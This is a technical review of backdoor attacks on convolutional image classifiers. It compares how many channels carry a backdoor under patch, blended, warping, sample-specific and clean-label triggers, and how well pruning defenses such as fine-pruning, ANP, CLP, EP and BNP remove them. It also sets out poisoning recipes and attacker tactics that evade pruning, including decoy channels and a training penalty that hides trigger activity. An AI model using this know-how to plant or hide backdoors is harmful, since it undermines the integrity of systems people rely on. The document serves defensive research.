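# How trigger type and CNN architecture change the number of channels that carry a backdoor

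## What is counted, and how

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier assign images that carry a particular mark, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, while it still classifies ordinary images correctly. The attacker usually adds doctored images to the training set, and the network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. One early attack used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt that attack on a face-recognition network by pasting the glasses onto photographs of 180 of 1,283 people and relabeling those photographs as one target person. The network still recognized 97.8% of clean faces, and it identified every test face with the glasses as the target.

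Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels that each respond to some visual pattern. In many backdoored networks, deleting a small share of the channels disables the backdoor and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It is less clear whether that share depends on the network's design or on the kind of trigger, such as a sticker in the corner or faint noise across the whole picture. Few papers report the number of channels, and those that do are not all counting the same thing. Most of the experiments date from 2021 and 2022. They describe backdoors in the standard test networks of those years and are no guide to how well defenses work today.

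### Channels, poisoned images and two percentages

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of weights, often three positions wide and three high, and as deep as the number of input channels. It produces one output map, called a channel, which shows how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Many of the papers call a channel a "neuron", which can mislead newcomers because one such neuron may have several thousand weights. ResNet-18, the network used in most of the experiments, has about 11 million weights, but *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) counts only 4,810 neurons in it. That count is consistent with 4,800 channels plus ten output units, one for each class.

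Pruning a channel means setting its filter's weights to zero, so that its map no longer depends on the image. Wu and Wang leave the channel's bias, a constant term, unchanged because removing it could reduce accuracy on clean images. A pruned channel in their experiments may therefore still pass on a constant, but it can no longer react to a trigger.

The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that the attacker alters. In the standard recipe, the attacker adds the trigger to each chosen image and changes its label to the target class. Wu and Wang apply this to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They alter 5% of the images in each of the nine other classes, so the target class grows from 5,000 images to 7,250 and each of the others shrinks to 4,750. A network trained on this set learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

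Two percentages then describe the network. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. ASR excludes the target class's own images because they would count as successes even in a network with no backdoor. Even without a backdoor, a ten-class network with 94% accuracy gets 6% of images wrong, and if the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, it assigns about 0.7% of the images from other classes to the target class. An ASR of 1% after pruning is therefore about as good as no backdoor, and the difference between 0.5% and 1.5% matters little.

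These definitions suit the all-to-one attack, in which every triggered image goes to the same class. Some papers add an all-to-all attack, which succeeds when a triggered image is assigned to the class after its own. Liu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign detector with a trigger that could cause any wrong answer. They defined success there by the loss of accuracy, so their traffic-sign percentages should not go in the same column as the others.

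### Five families of trigger

A patch trigger covers a few pixels in a fixed place. BadNets, the attack that much of the later work builds on, typically puts a three-by-three checkerboard in a corner of a CIFAR-10 image.

A blended trigger is one fixed pattern, such as random noise, that the attacker mixes into the whole of each image at a strength of perhaps 20%.

Warping attacks bend the image instead of adding a pattern to it. WaNet, the example in the 2021 and 2022 comparisons, bends it so slightly that a viewer is unlikely to notice that edges have moved.

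The input-aware attack (IAB) and the sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) use sample-specific triggers, which have a different pixel pattern in every image. In IAB, a second network generates the pattern, and the attacker trains this network together with the classifier.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. The trigger may be a set of checkerboards in the corners or a wavy stripe across the image. In the checkerboard version, the attacker also perturbs the poisoned images to make their real content harder to learn, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger.

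The trigger families overlap, which makes differences in channel counts harder to explain. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) groups WaNet with the two sample-specific attacks because a warp changes different pixels in different images. A clean-label attack that uses checkerboards is also a patch attack. If it occupies more channels than BadNets, the cause could be the labels, the perturbation of the images or the number of patches rather than the shape of the trigger.

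### Three designs of network

ResNet consists of blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The number in a ResNet's name is its depth in layers. VGG is an older, simpler design that stacks convolutional layers without shortcuts. Compact networks such as MobileNet-V2 save computation by splitting the convolution into two steps. In the depthwise step, each filter receives only one input channel. One-by-one filters then mix the channels.

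A percentage of channels does not mean quite the same thing in all three architectures. Shortcuts link channels across layers by adding, for example, channel 17 of one layer to channel 17 of another. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) found that the trigger activated almost the same channel numbers in the last two residual blocks of an infected ResNet-18. They propose pruning each such group as a whole, so one removal in their count is several in a layer-by-layer count. Depthwise convolution also causes double counting, because each depthwise channel takes its input from exactly one channel in the layer before. Pruning either channel disables both, yet both count toward the network's total. Neither complication arises in VGG, which has no shortcuts or depthwise convolutions.

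### Four numbers with one name

The removal count is the measure closest to the question. Channels are ranked by some rule and pruned from the top of the list, and the count is the number removed when ASR first falls below a stated level. The first fall is used because ASR can rise again. In Wu and Wang's quickest run, with only 20 optimization steps, ASR dropped sharply, then rose after more than a tenth of the units were pruned. Zheng and colleagues saw it return to 100% for some attacks when they pruned nearly every channel. They attributed this to the network being too damaged to make meaningful predictions.

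A removal count, the number of channels removed before a backdoor stops working, depends on both the backdoor and the rule used to rank the channels. A poor rule ranks harmless channels ahead of the ones that carry the backdoor, which raises the count even though the backdoor is the same. Wu and Wang report that a patch backdoor in ResNet-18 survived until about 5% of the units were removed, so 5% is an upper limit on what was needed. The smallest sufficient set could be much smaller, but finding it directly would mean trying combinations among 4,800 channels.

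The second quantity comes from removing one channel at a time and putting it back. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second paper by the same group, from NeurIPS 2022, define it through a "backdoor loss". This is the average error (cross-entropy) of the network on triggered images, measured against their true labels, so it is high as long as the backdoor works. For channel k of layer l, the sensitivity is

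α(F, l, k) = L(F) − L(F without channel k of layer l)

where F is the network and L the backdoor loss. Their set of backdoor neurons contains every channel whose α exceeds a threshold τ greater than zero. The definition fixes no value for τ, and the size of the set depends on it.

Li and colleagues use nearly the same measure with the opposite sign. They compute the loss on triggered images against the attacker's label instead of the true one, so it rises when pruning weakens the backdoor. They also warn against choosing channels to prune directly from these values, because the effect of removing several channels together is not the sum of their individual effects. They use reinforcement learning to search for a set instead.

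The single-removal count can be lower or higher than the removal count. Suppose two channels each carry enough of the trigger's signal to flip the output. If only one is removed, the other still flips it, so both have an α near zero and neither enters the set, though ending the backdoor takes two removals. Now suppose the signal passes through one channel in each of five successive layers. Removing any one of them ends the backdoor, so the set has five members but the removal count is one. Such chains seem likely in practice, because Li and colleagues found that backdoor channels tend to have strong connections to other backdoor channels in the previous layer.

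A third way is to ask how strongly each channel reacts to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues, in the Lipschitz paper, call this the trigger-activated change, or TAC:

TACₗₖ = (1/|D|) · Σₓ ‖Fₗₖ(x) − Fₗₖ(δ(x))‖₂

Here D is a set of test images, δ(x) is image x with the trigger added, and Fₗₖ is the output map of channel k in layer l. The measure is the size of the difference between a channel's output maps with and without the trigger, averaged over the images in D. The paper reports this measure for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where a few channels in some layers had values far from the rest.

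"The outliers in TAC" is a natural reading of "the backdoor neurons", but the definition has no cut-off, so any count depends on where the reader sets the threshold. The norm adds up differences over all positions in the map, and maps in early layers are larger, so comparing channels within a layer is safer than comparing them between layers. A channel's strong reaction to the trigger also doesn't prove that it has a strong influence, because the next layer may give it little weight.

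Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) still use TAC in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They call it an "oracle metric", meaning that it requires the trigger, which a real defender does not have. They hold that the scores defenders can compute often agree poorly with it. Their version keeps the sign of the change, while the 2022 version takes only its size, so a channel that the trigger switches off scores high on the 2022 version and negative on the 2025 one. Liu and colleagues had already pointed out that a backdoor could work this way, by suppressing channels that clean images activate.

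Iwahana and colleagues focus on the last layer before the classifier's output, where adding the vector of average changes caused by the trigger to a clean image's representation approximates that of a triggered image. In this view, the backdoor is a direction with some component along every channel, so the number of channels that carry it again depends on the cutoff one chooses.

The last measure is the share of channels that a defense prunes. It is the easiest to obtain and, I think, the weakest sign of a backdoor's size.

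The number of channels counted as carrying a backdoor depends first on when the defender stops pruning. Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of three networks, starting with the least active channels, and found three phases. The first channels removed were inactive on both clean and triggered images, so removing them had no effect. The next were activated only by the trigger, and removing them made the attack collapse. Further pruning reduced clean accuracy. The attack collapsed after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been removed, but these percentages don't measure how much of the layer carried the backdoor, because they include the inactive channels from the first phase, which may have been the majority.

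Pruning more units can leave a stronger backdoor than pruning fewer. Against a blended trigger, one setting of Wu and Wang's method pruned 233 units and left an attack success rate of 0.46%, while another pruned 296 and left a rate of 31.34%.

Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can deliberately control which channels carry the backdoor. Their "pruning-aware" attacker first prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining channels, and then restores the pruned ones as decoys. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, this confined both clean and backdoor activity to between 3% and 15% of the last layer's channels. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning removed the backdoor. An attacker can therefore partly choose how concentrated the backdoor is, so comparisons between triggers hold only for attackers who leave this to ordinary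 training.

### How each method ranks the channels

Fine-pruning (FP) is a 2018 method by Liu and colleagues. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and prunes channels, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount. The defender then briefly trains the network on clean data. The least active channels are pruned first because a backdoor is thought to use spare capacity, so its channels should have low activations when no trigger is present.

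Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) ranks channels by how fragile they make the network. Wu and Wang noticed that small changes to the weights of a backdoored network can make it assign clean images to the target class, even without a trigger. They attribute this to dormant backdoor channels, which activate when their weights or biases are scaled slightly. ANP runs two opposing optimizations. One searches for the changes to weights and biases, each at most a fraction ε of the original value, that most harm the network's performance on clean images. The other adjusts a mask between 0 and 1 on every channel to keep the network accurate both with and without those changes. ANP then prunes the channels whose final mask value is below a threshold. In the main experiments, ε was 0.4, the threshold was 0.2, and the defender had 500 clean images. Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive channels have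 no part in the backdoor, which would put harmless channels near the top of the ranking.

Channel Lipschitz pruning, or CLP, needs no images. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is a small change with a large effect, so the channels that detect it ought to have large constants. The exact constant is hard to compute, but Zheng and colleagues bound it by a product: the norm of the channel's own weights times the largest stretching factor of every earlier layer. The earlier factors are the same for all channels of a layer and drop out of the comparison. What remains is one number per channel, σₖ, which comes straight from the weights. CLP prunes channel k when

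σₖ > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and the standard deviation of these numbers within the layer. The threshold u is the only setting. As direct support Zheng and colleagues show that most channels with outlying TAC also have an unusually high bound, but that plot covers one network with one patch trigger. For the other triggers the link rests on the fact that pruning worked.

Entropy pruning (EP) and batch-norm pruning (BNP) start from a channel's values over many images. In the pre-activation paper, Zheng and colleagues record the largest value in the channel's map before the nonlinear step. These values roughly follow a bell curve in a harmless channel but form two separate humps in a backdoor channel, one for clean images and one for triggered images.

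EP is for a defender who has the poisoned training set. It rescales each channel's values to the same variance and computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest entropy for a given variance, so a channel with two humps has lower entropy. EP prunes channels whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the layer's mean.

BNP suits a defender with a trained network and a few clean images. It relies on batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales each channel using a mean and variance recorded during training. If a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, the recorded values describe a mixture of clean and triggered images. BNP compares them with the mean and variance on clean images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It then prunes channels whose divergence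 is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. For example, with 10% poisoning, and with clean and triggered values forming two humps of equal width, a trigger that shifts a channel by five standard deviations gives a divergence of about 0.28, while a shift of one standard deviation gives about 0.006. Both rules fail if the humps lie close together, a limit Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

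### The shared experiments of 2022

Much of the evidence on trigger types comes from the CLP paper and the EP/BNP paper. Both test ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In both, the attacker poisons 10% of the training images by default and targets class 0. The patches are 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5×5 on Tiny ImageNet. SSBA appears only on Tiny ImageNet because it needs larger images. Both papers set u to 3 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP uses 5, while EP and BNP use 4.

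The three rules suit this question because none of them retrains the network after pruning, so any fall in ASR comes from the pruned channels alone. ANP has the same advantage. FP retrains the network after pruning, so one cannot tell how much of the fall came from each step.

In the two papers, the group very probably pruned the same trained networks with different rules. Before any defense, both papers report the same clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10: 93.86% and 100% for BadNets, 94.17% and 99.62% for the blended attack, and 93.87% and 97.91% for IAB. Separately trained networks do not usually match to two decimals. If the networks are the same, agreement between the papers shows that several rules find a sufficient set in one network, but not that a second training run would give the same result. The main results also do not include the spread over repeated runs.

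The CLP paper's comparison of poisoning rates also contains an error. According to the text, the clean-label attack does best against CLP at a poisoning rate of 1%, with an ASR of about 10%, but the table lists that ASR in the 10% row. The 1% row repeats most of the main results, which the paper describes as using a 10% rate. The two row labels are probably swapped, and any argument from the table about the effect of the poisoning rate should wait until someone has checked.

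### A ceiling from the threshold

The main results of both papers give accuracy and ASR, but not the number of pruned channels. The threshold limits how many channels can be pruned, but neither paper states the maximum, so the calculation below is this report's own.

Cantelli's inequality holds for any collection of numbers, whatever its shape: at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) of them can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. The proof for a layer is short. Let the layer have n channels, and let k of them score more than u standard deviations above the mean. Measure all scores in standard deviations from the mean, so that they sum to zero and their squares sum to n. The k high scores sum to more than ku, and the remaining n − k must therefore sum to less than −ku. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and even then come to more than k²u²/(n − k). The high scores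 add more than ku² on top. Together,

n > ku² + k²u²/(n − k)

and this rearranges to k < n/(1 + u²). The same argument upside down covers EP, which prunes at the low end.

ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers, counting the three in its shortcuts, with five each of width 64, 128, 256 and 512. Rounding down in every layer gives the following.

| u | Largest share of a layer | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | All 20 layers | Share of 4,800 |
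|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 51 | 470 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 1 in 17 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 30 | 275 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 26 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 170 | 3.5% |

If CLP at u = 5 brings the ASR of a Tiny ImageNet network close to zero, then pruning at most 170 channels was enough to disable the backdoor. This figure is an upper bound rather than a measured count. CLP may have pruned far fewer channels, and an even smaller set might have sufficed. Some of the pruned channels are probably harmless. If the scores in a clean ResNet-18 followed a bell curve, six or seven of its 4,800 channels would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and CLP at u = 3 would prune them.

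The ceiling also depends only on u and the widths of the layers. If pruning at u = 5 removes both a patch backdoor and a warp backdoor, both get the same ceiling of 170, so the ceiling alone cannot rank triggers. It drops from 470 on CIFAR-10 to 170 on Tiny ImageNet because Zheng and colleagues chose a stricter threshold, so the drop is not evidence that backdoors are more concentrated there. A tighter ceiling for a particular backdoor requires the highest u at which its ASR still collapses. For VGG-16 with a patch, Zheng and colleagues found that the best u was about 9, which lowers the ceiling to 1 in 82 of a layer's channels.

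A high ASR after pruning does not establish a minimum number of channels that carry the backdoor. The backdoor may occupy more channels in some layer than the rule can remove, because many high scores in one layer raise the standard deviation and make each score stand out less. But the rule may equally have ranked the wrong channels first, in which case pruning a few others might have removed the backdoor.

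## Local patches

The patch is the simplest trigger, and researchers have counted the channels that carry it more often than those for any other trigger. In Wu and Wang's experiments, a ResNet-18 poisoned with the 3×3 BadNets checkerboard classifies 99.97% of triggered test images as the target class.

In principle, a single filter can detect such a patch. A three-by-three first-layer filter has 27 weights on a color image, one for each of the 27 numbers that make up the patch. Suppose white is 1, black is 0, and the checkerboard has white corners and a white center. The filter can have a weight of +4 at the five white positions and −5 at the four black ones, in all three colors. On an evenly lit area, the weights cancel and the response is zero. A sharp vertical or horizontal edge produces at most 9. The checkerboard produces 60, and no other three-by-three piece of an image produces as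 much. With a bias of −50 and the usual step that turns negative values into zero, the channel outputs 10 on the patch and zero everywhere on almost every natural photograph.

The later layers only have to carry that one signal to the output, which could take as few as one channel per layer. Training may use more, because gradient descent adjusts all the channels at once and may strengthen every one that responds slightly to the patch, so how far the signal spreads has to be measured.

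### Two channels in a digit classifier

The clearest counts come from two small networks that Wu and Wang trained on MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits. A tenth of the training images had a square in the bottom right corner. The first network has two convolutional layers with 48 channels between them, then a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer. The second has five fully connected layers and no convolutions. A fully connected unit has a separate weight for every input, while a convolutional filter reuses a few weights at every position. Wu and Wang applied ANP, their pruning method, to different parts of the first network.

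| Part of the network open to pruning | Units pruned | Share | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network: convolutional layers | 2 of 48 | 4.2% | 99.99% | 0.43% | 99.34% | 99.04% |
| Convolutional network: fully connected layer | 150 of 512 | 29.3% | 99.99% | 4.42% | 99.34% | 92.48% |
| Convolutional network: both | 8 of 560 | 1.4% | 99.99% | 0.32% | 99.34% | 99.22% |
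| Fully connected network | 560 of 2,000 | 28.0% | 100.00% | 1.93% | 98.08% | 93.86% |

Pruning two channels was enough to remove the backdoor, so the smallest sufficient set has one or two channels. When ANP could choose from the whole network, it pruned eight units with almost the same result, so at least six of them were unnecessary. Even in a network this small, a defense can prune four times as many units as it needs to.

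Wu and Wang conjecture that the units most closely related to a simple trigger tend to be in the shallow layers, meaning the convolutional ones. Their experiment cannot test this properly because the network's shallow layers are its only convolutional ones. Both pruned channels came from the deeper of the two convolutional layers.

The type of layer alone could explain the result. A convolutional layer can gather the evidence for the patch into one or two maps. The fully connected layer then receives that evidence at fixed places in its input, and any of its 512 units can learn to use it. A defender who started at the fully connected layer would therefore have far more to remove than one who started at the convolutional layer. The second network fits this explanation too. Each unit in its first layer has its own weights for the corner pixels, which are black in nearly every clean digit. The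 clean images therefore hardly constrain those weights, and many units can learn the trigger without reducing accuracy. A breakdown of the 560 pruned units by layer would have tested this conjecture better, but Wu and Wang give only the total.

Evidence from a deeper network also counts against a strong version of the conjecture. In the pre-activation paper, Zheng and colleagues measured how much removing single channels weakened a BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18. In one of the layers they plotted, the fifteenth of the 17 convolutional layers on the network's main path, both of their pruning rules, EP and BNP, picked out the most sensitive channels. A shallow layer may still be the first to detect the patch, but the backdoor also depends on particular channels close to the output, so a defender can target it in shallow or late layers.

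### From 240 units to two in ResNet-18

ANP had to prune 5% of ResNet-18's units, about 240, before Wu and Wang's BadNets backdoor failed. That share is above the 1.4% that ANP removed from the whole digit classifier, and slightly above the 4.2% it removed from the classifier's convolutional channels. This is puzzling because a three-by-three patch should require no more detectors in a large network than in a small one, so its share of the channels should shrink as the network grows.

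Part of the explanation is that ANP also prunes harmless but fragile units. A clean network has such units too, since it loses accuracy when Wu and Wang perturb its weights, although less than a backdoored network does. They suspect that these units receive low mask values late in the optimization. Consistent with this, ANP had to prune about one percentage point more of the network, some 48 units, after 2,000 iterations than after fewer.

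The loss of clean accuracy supports the same conclusion. At its default settings, ANP cut the ASR of the BadNets network to 0.45%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.20%, the largest drop among the six attacks compared. Removing channels that serve only the backdoor should barely affect clean accuracy. Ties may have inflated the figure further, because many masks end at exactly zero and ANP cannot rank the units that share that value. The few that matter could be anywhere among them.

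A second measurement suggests that almost all of the 240 were unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues gradually changed each rule's threshold until ASR fell below 10%, then recorded how many channels the rule had pruned, which is a removal count in the strict sense. The table lists these counts next to the scores at the default thresholds. Those scores also cover CLP, the Lipschitz paper's own rule.

| Rule | All-to-one: clean accuracy | All-to-one: ASR | All-to-one: removal count | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: ASR | All-to-all: removal count |
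|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.86% | 100.00% | – | 94.60% | 93.89% | – |
| CLP | 93.46% | 1.38% | not reported | 93.69% | 1.06% | not reported |
| EP | 93.88% | 0.86% | 2 | 94.49% | 0.61% | 7 |
| BNP | 93.60% | 1.60% | 3 | 94.25% | 0.72% | 10 |
| ANP | 93.47% | 3.53% | 4 | 90.29% | 86.22% | 235 |

The accuracy and ASR columns measure how well each defense worked. For CLP, EP and BNP at u = 3, they show only that pruning some set of at most 470 channels was enough to suppress the backdoor. The removal counts are far more informative. Pruning two channels with EP, about 0.04% of the network, lowered the all-to-one ASR to 5.22% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 93.86%.

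ANP needed four channels here and about 240 units in Wu and Wang's experiment, with the same rule and architecture. But the two groups trained separate networks. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images instead of 5%, used a random three-by-three pattern instead of a checkerboard as the trigger, and stopped at a lenient ASR of 10%. These differences don't obviously explain a sixtyfold gap, and nobody appears to have run both procedures on one network. The results are still compatible, because Wu and Wang's 240 units were only an upper limit. The lower count shows that a patch backdoor in ResNet-18 can depend on as few as two channels, but it comes from one network, so it does not establish how often that happens.

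The results for Tiny ImageNet include only ASR, clean accuracy, and upper limits on the number of channels pruned. CLP at u = 5, which can prune at most 170 channels, reduced the ASR of the patch from 99.89% to 0.61% and clean accuracy from 62.99% to 62.94%. EP and BNP at u = 4, with a limit of 275 channels, reduced the ASR from 97.38% to 0.86% and 1.60%, respectively. Zheng and colleagues could not get the all-to-all attack to work with 200 classes.

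The amount of poisoned data makes little difference to whether pruning removes a patch. In the pre-activation paper's experiments, EP left an all-to-one ASR of 0.91%, 0.83% and 0.86% with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned, and BNP never left more than 2.16%. The labels in the CLP paper's comparison of poisoning rates are very likely swapped, because the clean accuracies it lists for its two BadNets networks at 10% poisoning, 95.03% and 94.75%, are exactly those that the pre-activation paper lists at 1%. With the labels corrected, CLP left an all-to-one ASR of 2.76% at 1% poisoning, 6.42% at 5% and 1.38% at 10%.

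### One patch, ten targets

The all-to-all backdoor took seven channels under EP and ten under BNP, about three times as many as the all-to-one backdoor. A plausible reason is that an all-to-one trigger only has to raise a single output, whatever else the image contains. In the all-to-all attack, the network must combine the patch with what it recognizes in the image, so that it classifies a plane with the patch as a car and a car with the patch as a bird. Ten channels are still only about 0.2% of those in ResNet-18.

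ANP had to prune 235 channels to defeat the same attack, and clean accuracy fell to 80.00%. Without EP's result for comparison, the backdoor would have seemed to be spread through a twentieth of the network. It is unclear why ANP ranks the channels so badly in this case. The choice of targets cannot be the whole reason, because ANP removed an all-to-all version of the sample-specific attack IAB in Wu and Wang's own tests.

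Pruning channels by peak activation, an older rule, can fail to remove a backdoor even when some channels visibly respond to the trigger. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. When they plotted the 128 channels of the last convolutional layer, some visibly responded to the square. They then pruned channels whose peak activation exceeded a cutoff, which they lowered step by step from about 32, the highest value on clean images. At a cutoff of 7, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy had fallen from 96.91% to 95.21%. At a cutoff of 6, ASR was 42.99% and clean accuracy was 91.38%.

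The AlexNet result does not establish that the square occupied many channels. When Zheng and colleagues tried the same rule, peak-activation pruning, on their ResNet-18 networks, the all-to-one ASR stayed at 100%, even though two channels were enough in that network. The rule reduced ASR to 6.67% for the all-to-all attack, which ANP had failed to remove. Survival after pruning is therefore not a reliable measure of how widely a backdoor has spread, because the all-to-all backdoor would count as more diffuse under ANP and the all-to-one backdoor under peak-activation pruning.

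### Sharing the credit among channels

A test that removes one channel at a time misses backups, such as two channels that can each sustain the backdoor alone. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For channel i it is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_O [m(S_O ∪ {i}) − m(S_O)]

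The sum runs over all n! orders O of removing the n channels. S_O is the set of channels removed after i in order O, and m is the network's ASR when only the channels in its argument remain. The value is therefore the average drop in ASR from removing channel i, across all orders.

In the example of the two backup channels, the ASR falls only when the second one is removed. Each is second in half of the removal orders, so each gets a value of 1/2 instead of zero. In a chain of five necessary channels, whichever is removed first causes the entire drop in ASR, so each gets 1/5.

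A real network has too many channels to evaluate all n! orders, so Guan and colleagues sample 50. They stop scoring within an order once ASR falls below a level such as 20%, and after the first 30 orders they make channels with high provisional values more likely to come early. When they compared their top 50 channels with those from a much longer run of 5,000 orders, 46 were in the longer run's top 70. The method needs triggered images, which a defender does not have, so they first reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images to one class.

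Their patches are colored squares of 5×5 or 10×10 pixels, larger than usual, on 96×96 images in 1% of the training set. The network is based on VGG-11. Pruning in Shapley order removed these backdoors after cutting about 1% of all neurons, while fine-pruning had to cut about 25%. Elsewhere they put the infected share at "under 1%". A standard VGG-11 has 2,752 convolutional channels, so 1% would be about 28, but their network is a variant and its number may differ. The 1% is rounded and read from a pruning curve, so it is another upper limit. It is still useful because the drop from 25% to 1% comes entirely from ranking the neurons better.

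After pruning, the attack success rate (ASR) was low for every attack Guan and colleagues tried. For BadNets patches, it was 0.34% on MNIST, 0.06% on CIFAR-10, 0.49% on traffic signs and 0.35% on faces. It was 0.60% for a pair of glasses on faces, and 0.98% for the Trojan attack, whose trigger the attacker optimizes against an already trained network. For IAB and WaNet, whose triggers vary from image to image, it was 0.15% and 0.93%. Guan and colleagues write that these two attacks also rely on a small number of neurons, but they give no separate count for them. The final ASRs also reflect some retraining on one clean image per class. This retraining probably contributed little, since Neural Cleanse, a defense that relies on retraining, left an ASR of 46.32% on CIFAR-10 with the same ten images.

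### Patches that survive fine-pruning

All of these counts describe networks trained with particular settings, and those settings can determine whether fine-pruning removes a backdoor. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained networks with the sunglasses backdoor that Liu and colleagues had removed by fine-pruning, varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimizer. Fine-pruning no longer worked with some of these settings. In their main comparison, it reduced the ASR of the sunglasses trigger only from 99.98% to 95.97%, and that of a sticky note on traffic signs from 99.82% to 99.69%.

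Veldanda and Garg attribute the failure of fine-pruning to its false assumption that backdoor channels are inactive on clean inputs. In these networks, clean faces also activated the channels that carried the backdoor, so a defender who prunes the least active channels first reaches them only after removing others that the network needs. This does not show how many channels carried the backdoor, because two active channels would escape fine-pruning as easily as two hundred. The results are also not typical, because Veldanda and Garg searched for the settings that made the attacks most effective.

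Two more of their networks combine the same sunglasses trigger with lipstick and colored eyebrows. When all three triggers led to the same person, the sunglasses still had an ASR of 94.94% after fine-pruning. When each led to a different person, fine-pruning reduced the sunglasses to 0%, but left the eyebrows at 82.34% and the lipstick at 52.36%. The ASR of the same trigger on the same kind of image therefore ranged from 0% to 96% after the same defense, depending on how the attacker trained the network. The second network's results also suggest that separate backdoors can use partly separate channels, although the retraining at the end of fine-pruning may have affected the three backdoors unequally.

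Veldanda and Garg also tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10 that triggers only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. Its ASR was still 99.62% after fine-pruning. They designed this attack against Artificial Brain Stimulation, a defense that looks for a single neuron able to send every image to the target class by itself. As they had predicted, that defense failed because this backdoor needs several neurons to be active at once.

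If the backdoor depends on one channel for the triangle and another for the square, losing either channel disables it, so a defender might need to remove only one. The defender would have to remove more if the network had backup channels for both shapes, but Veldanda and Garg did not test whether it did.

An attacker can also try to hide a patch backdoor by training the network to suppress the signal that a defense uses to detect it. Zheng and colleagues added a penalty to BadNets training for any difference between a channel's values on clean and triggered images. Training collapsed under a heavy penalty, presumably because a network cannot treat two images differently if all its channels respond to them alike. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the attack reached an ASR of 100%, but pruning still removed most of its effect. EP reduced the ASR to 9.23%, and BNP reduced it to 0.32%.

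## Blended images

A blended trigger changes every pixel of an image slightly. The attacker chooses a pattern t as large as the image and replaces each poisoned image x with

αt + (1 − α)x

where α is the blend ratio. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and drew every value of the pattern at random between 0 and 255. Where a pixel value of 100 meets a pattern value of 200, the result is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The photograph keeps four-fifths of its contrast under a layer of grain that is identical in every poisoned image. With 5% of the images from the other classes poisoned, their ResNet-18 assigned every triggered test image to the target class and still classified 94.82% of clean images correctly.

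### Why a blend might need more channels

The blend changes each pixel only slightly, but the changes add up across the image. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which is close to the real figures for CIFAR-10. The average squared change is then about 0.006 for each of the image's 3,072 values, or 18 in total. A black-and-white 3×3 patch changes 27 values, with an average squared change of about 0.31 each, or 8.4 in total. By this measure, the blend alters the image more than the patch does.

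A three-by-three filter covers only 27 numbers at a time, and within that window the squared change from a blended image is about a fiftieth of that from a patch. The network therefore has to combine weak evidence from many positions. The blended pattern also differs from place to place, so a filter tuned to one part of it is of little use elsewhere. Both facts suggest that a blend should occupy more channels than a patch.

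In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and process each tile separately at first. Their blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, and they point out that the network must look for different features in different tiles. They also averaged each trigger's effect on a network's internal values to get one direction per network, then removed that direction from the weights. ASR fell below 5% for every attack except the blend on CIFAR-100. The 13 CIFAR-100 networks in that comparison kept an average ASR of 15.9%. At most three of them had the blended trigger, so those must have averaged more than 50%.

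This result fits the idea that a blend spreads more widely, but it doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, because transformers have no convolutional channels and a single direction can involve all of a layer's units.

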